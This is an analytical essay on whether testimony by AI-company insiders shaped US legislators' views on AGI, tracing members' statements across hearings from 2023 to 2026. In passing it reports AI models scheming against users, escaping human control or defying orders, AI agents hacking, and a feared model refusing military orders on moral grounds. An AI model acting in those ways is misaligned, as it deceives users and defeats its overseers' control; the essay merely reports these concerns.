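Several legislators who treat AI mainly as a security issue said more about AGI in 2025 than in 2023, but there is little evidence that testimony from company insiders changed their minds. Most of those whose views can be traced had either voiced similar concerns before the testimony or credited something else for their views.

### What would show influence

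The best evidence would be a member who changed their view after hearing an insider and said the testimony was the reason. Comparing hearings would also help. If members were thinking about AGI because of insiders, they should have said little about it at hearings where no insider testified.

Any of this evidence can mislead. Views change over two years for many reasons, and politicians don't always know or admit what persuaded them. Committees also choose their own witnesses. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party invited Jack Clark and Mark Beall in June 2025, so somebody there was presumably already interested in advanced AI.

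Members also quote witnesses to support positions they already hold. That may sway colleagues, but the testimony hasn't changed the mind of the member quoting it.

### Members before and after

Richard Blumenthal, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, is the legislator most likely to have been influenced by the testimony. In May 2023 his biggest nightmare about AI was job losses, but after Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified that July, he began to cite timelines of a few years. He took those timelines from witnesses but left out their caveats. His fear of superhuman AI predated the July testimony, since he had brought a quotation from Sam Altman about superhuman machine intelligence to the May hearing. By the end of the September 2024 hearing, he was saying that the date of AGI's arrival shouldn't matter. The testimony seems to have given him dates to cite rather than a new reason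 to regulate.

Josh Hawley's public position changed more. In 2023 he worried mainly about what AI companies would do to workers, children and consumers, and he didn't use the term AGI at the September 2024 hearing. A year later he and Blumenthal introduced a testing bill that defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) and mentioned possible nationalisation. By then he had questioned insiders at three hearings, which makes some influence plausible. But *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post that collects statements by members of Congress, also quotes him as saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". His objection to transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits, is moral, and he could hold it without believing any forecast about AGI.

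Mike Rounds helped run the private forum in December 2023 where people from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed long-term risks. In the 2024 roadmap he asked other committees to define AGI, and in July 2025 he defined it himself in his own bill. He has also warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. Amodei gave a similar warning in 2023, but many biosecurity specialists say the same thing, so the similarity doesn't show where Rounds got the idea.

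Seth Moulton's record is evidence against the testimony having a direct effect. At the June 2025 hearing, according to the House Select Committee on China, he recalled an article he had published in the Boston Globe two years earlier. In it he warned that if America fell short in an AI arms race, "someone else will set the moral guardrails", and argued that autonomous weapons could become the most dangerous weapons ever seen because countries had agreed no limits on them. His 2025 call for something like the Geneva Conventions follows from that article. Clark added a short timeline to use against the moratorium on state AI laws.

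Raja Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act before any witness spoke. He had met Clark earlier, but nothing he repeated from that meeting concerned timelines, so the two men may not have discussed them. His opening statement relied instead on a press report and a film clip. The chairman said Krishnamoorthi would soon have to leave for another committee, so he may have missed most of what Clark later said about dates.

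Neal Dunn had met Clark too, and his question about blackmail came from Clark's newsletter. For both men, earlier contact probably mattered at least as much as anything Clark said that morning. Dunn asked the witnesses to keep talking to members, and Clark offered Nathaniel Moran of Texas "a more detailed private conversation" about electricity.

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, has not visibly changed his position on AGI. He had introduced his Chip Security Act before the hearing, so Clark was supporting a policy that Moolenaar already favored. During the hearing, Moolenaar asked Clark and Beall about chips. Members were still negotiating over the bill in November 2026.

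Ritchie Torres presented the race to ASI as a fact before asking Clark about it, and nothing in his remarks suggests that he formed the idea at the hearing.

The day's testimony did more to shape Dusty Johnson's reaction. After suggesting that the witnesses had frightened many members, he said, "Anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention." But he attributed the alarming points to Beall, who had never worked for one of the companies building AGI. He concluded that America had to win, which was close to the claim in the hearing's title that American AI "must lead".

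Jill Tokuda also credited Beall, telling him that his testimony "makes clear" that ASI was one of the largest existential threats. This was the most direct credit any member gave a witness that day. *What Washington Says About AGI* notes that her public statements on the subject are very limited, so there is little to compare it with.

There is better evidence that Moran stayed interested after the hearing, where he asked Clark and Beall about AI systems that do their own research. He later called for investment in ways to oversee such research, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House published the month after the hearing. But he had prepared his question beforehand, and the plan gave him a separate reason to raise the subject, so the testimony may only have reinforced his concern.

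Shontel Brown also heard Clark's forecast. Twelve weeks later, she was the senior Democrat at another House hearing on the future of AI. Her opening statement and questions covered jobs, fraud, bias and competition with China, but not AGI.

### How members explained their views

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave the clearest account of changing his mind. He said he had become much more worried over five years because AI algorithms evolve somewhat like living things, many of which have evolved to deceive. Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, attributed his change of mind to this comparison rather than to a witness.

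Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said she had left a tour feeling that AI raised some of the same basic questions as nuclear weapons, such as who should use it and under what rules.

Other members credited experts they had heard or read outside these hearings. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, cited Geoffrey Hinton and argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said Congress might want to listen because people who had helped create the technology called it an existential threat. Hinton and others had repeatedly said this in public, so neither member needed a hearing to learn it.

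A legislator's stated reason for a bill can mislead, as the case of Bernie Sanders shows, though he is not chiefly a security-minded member. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned about the danger of AI. Common Dreams reported that Sanders responded to the warning by noting that the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity, and said "that is why" he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. But he had already announced the ban on 3 September, days before Coxon left, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He then cited AI company leaders who acknowledged that they were losing control of their technology. Coxon can't have prompted the proposal, although insiders' public statements may well have.

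These explanations come from short quotations, and members rarely have reason to explain fully how they formed their views. The explanations still show that insiders could reach Congress without testifying. A legislator who read Clark's newsletter or saw an interview with Altman already knew much of what that witness would say under questioning.

### Hearings without company insiders

Members also discussed AGI when nobody from a company building it was on the panel. In the table, "insider" means a witness who was a current or former employee of a leading AI developer or large technology company, or a former OpenAI board member.

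| Hearing | Insiders | What members said |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell, Harris | Two of seven used the term AGI |
| 8 April 2025, House science subcommittee | None | None of the four opening statements mentioned AGI |
| 7 May 2025, House Judiciary subcommittee | Toner | None of nine asked about AGI |
| 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee | Altman, Smith | None of 22 asked about Altman's forecast in their first turns, though one asked about the singularity |
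| 5 June 2025, House Oversight Committee | None | Neither party's opening statement mentioned AGI |
| 25 June 2025, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Clark | Four of 14 used the terms AGI or ASI |
| 17 September 2025, House Oversight subcommittee | None | Three of six raised AGI, the singularity or machines that design better machines |

The share was highest at the last hearing, where the witnesses were Kinsey Fabrizio, who runs a technology trade association, and two think-tank researchers, Samuel Hammond and Nicol Turner Lee. None of them was an insider, which suggests that insiders are not the only witnesses who can make members take AGI seriously.

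Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee hearing *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), raised AGI timelines before any witness spoke. She said some experts expected AGI or the singularity within a few years, while others thought it was decades away or impossible. She later cited Elon Musk's prediction of 2026 and said people in the technology industry had told her it would take 1,000 or 2,000 days, which would mean between mid-2028 and early 2031, counting from the hearing. Her sources were insiders, or at least people close to the industry, but she had heard from them privately or through the press.

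Her opening statement in June had been quite different. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said AI was "no longer some futuristic idea" and concentrated on fraud, procurement and government efficiency. Clark had testified between her two hearings, but to a committee she didn't sit on. The simplest explanation is that the June hearing was about government use of AI, and the September hearing was about the technology's future.

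The June panel included the head of a company that makes AI assistants for businesses, but nobody who was trying to build AGI. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, nevertheless entered into the record a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, on models' ability to scheme against their users. He or his staff had found this evidence about loss of control without an insider's help.

At the September hearing, Hammond gave members more support for a short timeline than Clark had. He cited METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had been doubling every four to seven months, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would take it past nine hours, roughly a full working day, within eight to 14 months. Members could check this forecast later, although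 a system that completes one long programming task is not necessarily AGI.

The panel had some insider influence, because Hammond also repeated Clark's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. No member took it up, and Mace used Musk's date instead. Hammond told her that 2026 was "pretty aggressive". He expected AI to cross something like that threshold within the decade, and leaned towards 2029.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, then said Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, and nobody, including Hammond, corrected him. McGuire had turned a cautious answer into an earlier and firmer one, as Blumenthal had when he summarised Toner in 2024. When McGuire asked the other two witnesses for their dates, both said it would take longer.

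Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised the subject by quoting I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Decades before OpenAI existed, Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Burlison called AI one of his favourite topics and had evidently been reading about it for himself.

The comparison rules out a strong claim of influence, because members didn't need insiders to talk about AGI, and an insider's forecast wasn't enough to start a discussion at the two hearings in May 2025. But six members at one hearing are too few to show whether the testimony moved legislators, especially since that hearing came after Clark's and its topic encouraged speculation.

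Outside researchers may also have influenced legislators through an earlier hearing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) published the record of a session on 19 September 2023 with researchers from the policy research centres CSIS, RAND and CSET. Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan both filed statements for it, and fifteen months later they introduced their bill for an AI Safety Review Office to address extreme risks. The hearing shows that the two senators had advisers on these dangers who didn't work for AI companies, though the timing doesn't prove that the researchers persuaded them.

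### Counting the members who take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI* is the broadest attempt to find out how many members of Congress share these concerns. Its author used one language model to search for every current member's public statements on AI, and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. The author judged that roughly 20 members took it seriously, and the post lists 21, about 4% of the 535 voting members. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

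The author checked every quotation in the post and some of the scores, but warned that the scores were noisy. Some of the labels are also generous. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, is listed for saying that the AI race against China is moving faster than many people think, and Burlison for saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone who has never heard of AGI could agree with both. Torres is missing, despite his remarks about the race to ASI.

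The list is weak evidence that the testimony had an effect. Three of the 14 members who spoke at Clark's hearing are on it, or about 21%, compared with 4% of Congress as a whole. But for two of the three, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, the quotations given as evidence of their views come from that hearing, so they can't also show that insiders changed those views. Members who sit on a China committee were also more likely than most to have thought about advanced AI beforehand.

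A better count would score the same members' statements before and after each hearing, and compare them with similar members who weren't there.

### Rival explanations

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, called it "a significant wake-up call" at the April hearing, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, described R1 as the first reasoning model from outside America. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Ashley Hinson were still citing DeepSeek in June. R1's release easily explains why members were more worried about China in 2025 than in 2024, but it explains less well why some of them talked about AGI, since none of the four members who opened the April hearing talked about it.

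Even there, an AI company may have influenced what a member said. Obernolte told the subcommittee that, in one evaluation, DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. The transcript garbles the evaluator's name, but it was probably Anthropic. If so, Obernolte was repeating the company's claim, though none of its employees were on the panel.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Seven months later, Torres and Zach Nunn both compared AI with the Manhattan Project. The recommendation may have given them the idea, since the commission addressed it to Congress and linked AGI to rivalry with China. But neither mentioned the commission, and Dick Durbin had already used the same comparison in September 2024.

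Interest was also rising outside Congress's hearings. Transformer argued in June 2025 that Washington was "waking up" to AGI and that members were asking questions that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. But one article it cited, by Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was published a week before Clark testified. Transformer also compared the mood with a wave of concern in spring 2023 that had faded. Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, in April 2025. No member mentioned it at the June hearing, though some may have read it.

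Lobbying is easier to detect in arguments about state laws than in beliefs about timelines. Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, was spending at least $1 million on advertising for the moratorium. At the September hearing, Fabrizio asked Congress to pause enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. A legislator could agree with either campaign without believing that AGI was close or distant. Nunn's remarks about the Chinese company Zhipu echoed OpenAI's own and may reflect its influence, but they were about winning foreign customers, not AGI timelines.

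By 2026, members of Congress could cite incidents involving AI. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote the superintelligence ban with Sanders, said he was worried by frequent news that AI companies' models had "escaped human control or defied human orders", according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that hacking by AI agents had removed any lingering doubts. Both senators had questioned insiders at several hearings, so their choice to cite the hacking suggests that it influenced them more than the testimony did.

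Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes Congress's renewed attention to AI to another event, Anthropic's refusal to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because executives considered it too powerful. According to the article, Congress had paid little attention to AI since 2023 and 2024, when senators held three closed briefings for all members as well as the nine private forums. The article overlooks the 2025 hearings, but its explanation is plausible. Withholding a product means giving up sales, so it is a more convincing warning than a forecast, which requires no such sacrifice. However, insiders still made the decision, and Anthropic may have gained attention from it.

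Members' concerns still varied widely at a later private roundtable. According to a press report reproduced by Rep. Min's office, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. McGuire feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. He had asked about the singularity in September 2025, but this later concern doesn't depend on AGI.

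These causes overlap too much to separate cleanly. The hearings took place when AI was already in the news, partly because committees respond to the news. ChatGPT and GPT-4 preceded the 2023 hearings, and DeepSeek preceded those of 2025. Testimony may have helped members make sense of these events, but its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of the events themselves.

### Congressional staff

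Staff arrange hearings, interview witnesses and draft questions, so they may have been more open to influence than members. Sen. Schumer's office says in the roadmap that the hosts of the 2023 forums invited every senator and relevant Senate staff. Few senators attended the forum on long-term risk, so aides may have heard more of the discussion than senators did.

Some staff also tested AI systems. Before Clark's hearing, Krishnamoorthi's aides asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting eating disorders as a healthy choice. Claude refused, but DeepSeek wrote the post. Krishnamoorthi displayed both answers and used them to support his bill banning Chinese AI from federal agencies. The demonstration concerned safety filters rather than AGI, but it shows that members can get evidence from staff before any witness testifies.

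Donors worried about AI catastrophe have paid for some of the expertise in these offices. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said this could steer Congress towards speculative dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Supporters replied that Congress badly needed technical help and that the donors didn't direct the fellows' work.

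Both sides have a point, since a fellow can give honest advice and still have been hired because a funder thinks a particular danger deserves attention. The dispute could also make members suspicious of a witness, as when Hinson asked Clark about his colleagues' links to Open Philanthropy. If she saw his company as part of a political network, she had a reason to discount his forecast.

None of this shows that staff came to expect AGI sooner. No one appears to have surveyed them before and after the hearings about when they expected it, or asked who had persuaded them. Any claim that insiders persuaded Congress through its staff is therefore mostly a guess, though a reasonable one to investigate.

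### One forecast, several policies

A member can accept a short timeline without supporting the policy that the witness wants. Suppose two members both expect AGI in 2027 and agree that a licensing law would reduce the chance that people lose control of AI from 5% to 3%, but increase the chance that China builds AGI first from 30% to 40% (the percentages are invented). A member who thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as China building AGI first should support the law, because the two-point reduction is equivalent to 20 points of the lesser danger, and the law adds only ten. A member who thinks it would be twice as bad should oppose the law, because the same reduction is then equivalent to only four points.

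This fits what members said at Clark's hearing, where Torres wanted to hurry, Krishnamoorthi wanted to hold AGI back until it was safe, and Moulton wanted both to win the race and to negotiate limits. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has said that AGI may be the finish line of the race, and on that view a short timeline is a reason to develop AI faster.

Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off if nobody had discovered AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the country was now in a race. He would agree with many of the people who want to stop AI development that it is dangerous, but not that it can be stopped.

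The scores in *What Washington Says About AGI* also suggest that members fitted AGI into the priorities they already had. Members who took AGI seriously came from across the political spectrum, but those most concerned about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to discuss AI solely in terms of China. This evidence is weak because the scores are noisy and cover few members.

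Mace's questions in September 2025 show how this can happen. Hammond told her that his biggest concern about reaching the singularity was losing control, either of AI systems or of their spread. Mace replied by imagining an AI that could hack every system and power grid at once. In her second round she asked how to stop China from getting American chips, whether a chip bill had a House version and who was sponsoring another one. She has also said that if America falls behind China, all other risks "will seem tame by comparison". Mace could support existing bills on chip controls, whereas Hammond's remedy for loss of control was more research, so the conversation moved towards chips.

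Members who doubted the forecasts seldom said so directly. No member at the June or September 2025 hearings told a witness that AGI was a fantasy or that the date was wrong. Burlison came closest to rejecting what the forecasts imply, even though he had just quoted Good on machines that leave human intelligence far behind. He compared AI with the tractor, which made each farmer more productive, and argued that people would still be needed at the centre of the work. The comparison fails if Good was right about machines that outdo people at every intellectual task, because those machines, unlike a tractor, could replace the farmer's judgment.

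Others thought different problems were more urgent. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, worried that AI would take office jobs and advised young people to consider a trade. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told the subcommittee that job losses from AI were "not theoretical". He said he had expected to meet federal workers who had lost their jobs at a job fair in his district, but found even more information technology students and graduates who couldn't get hired.
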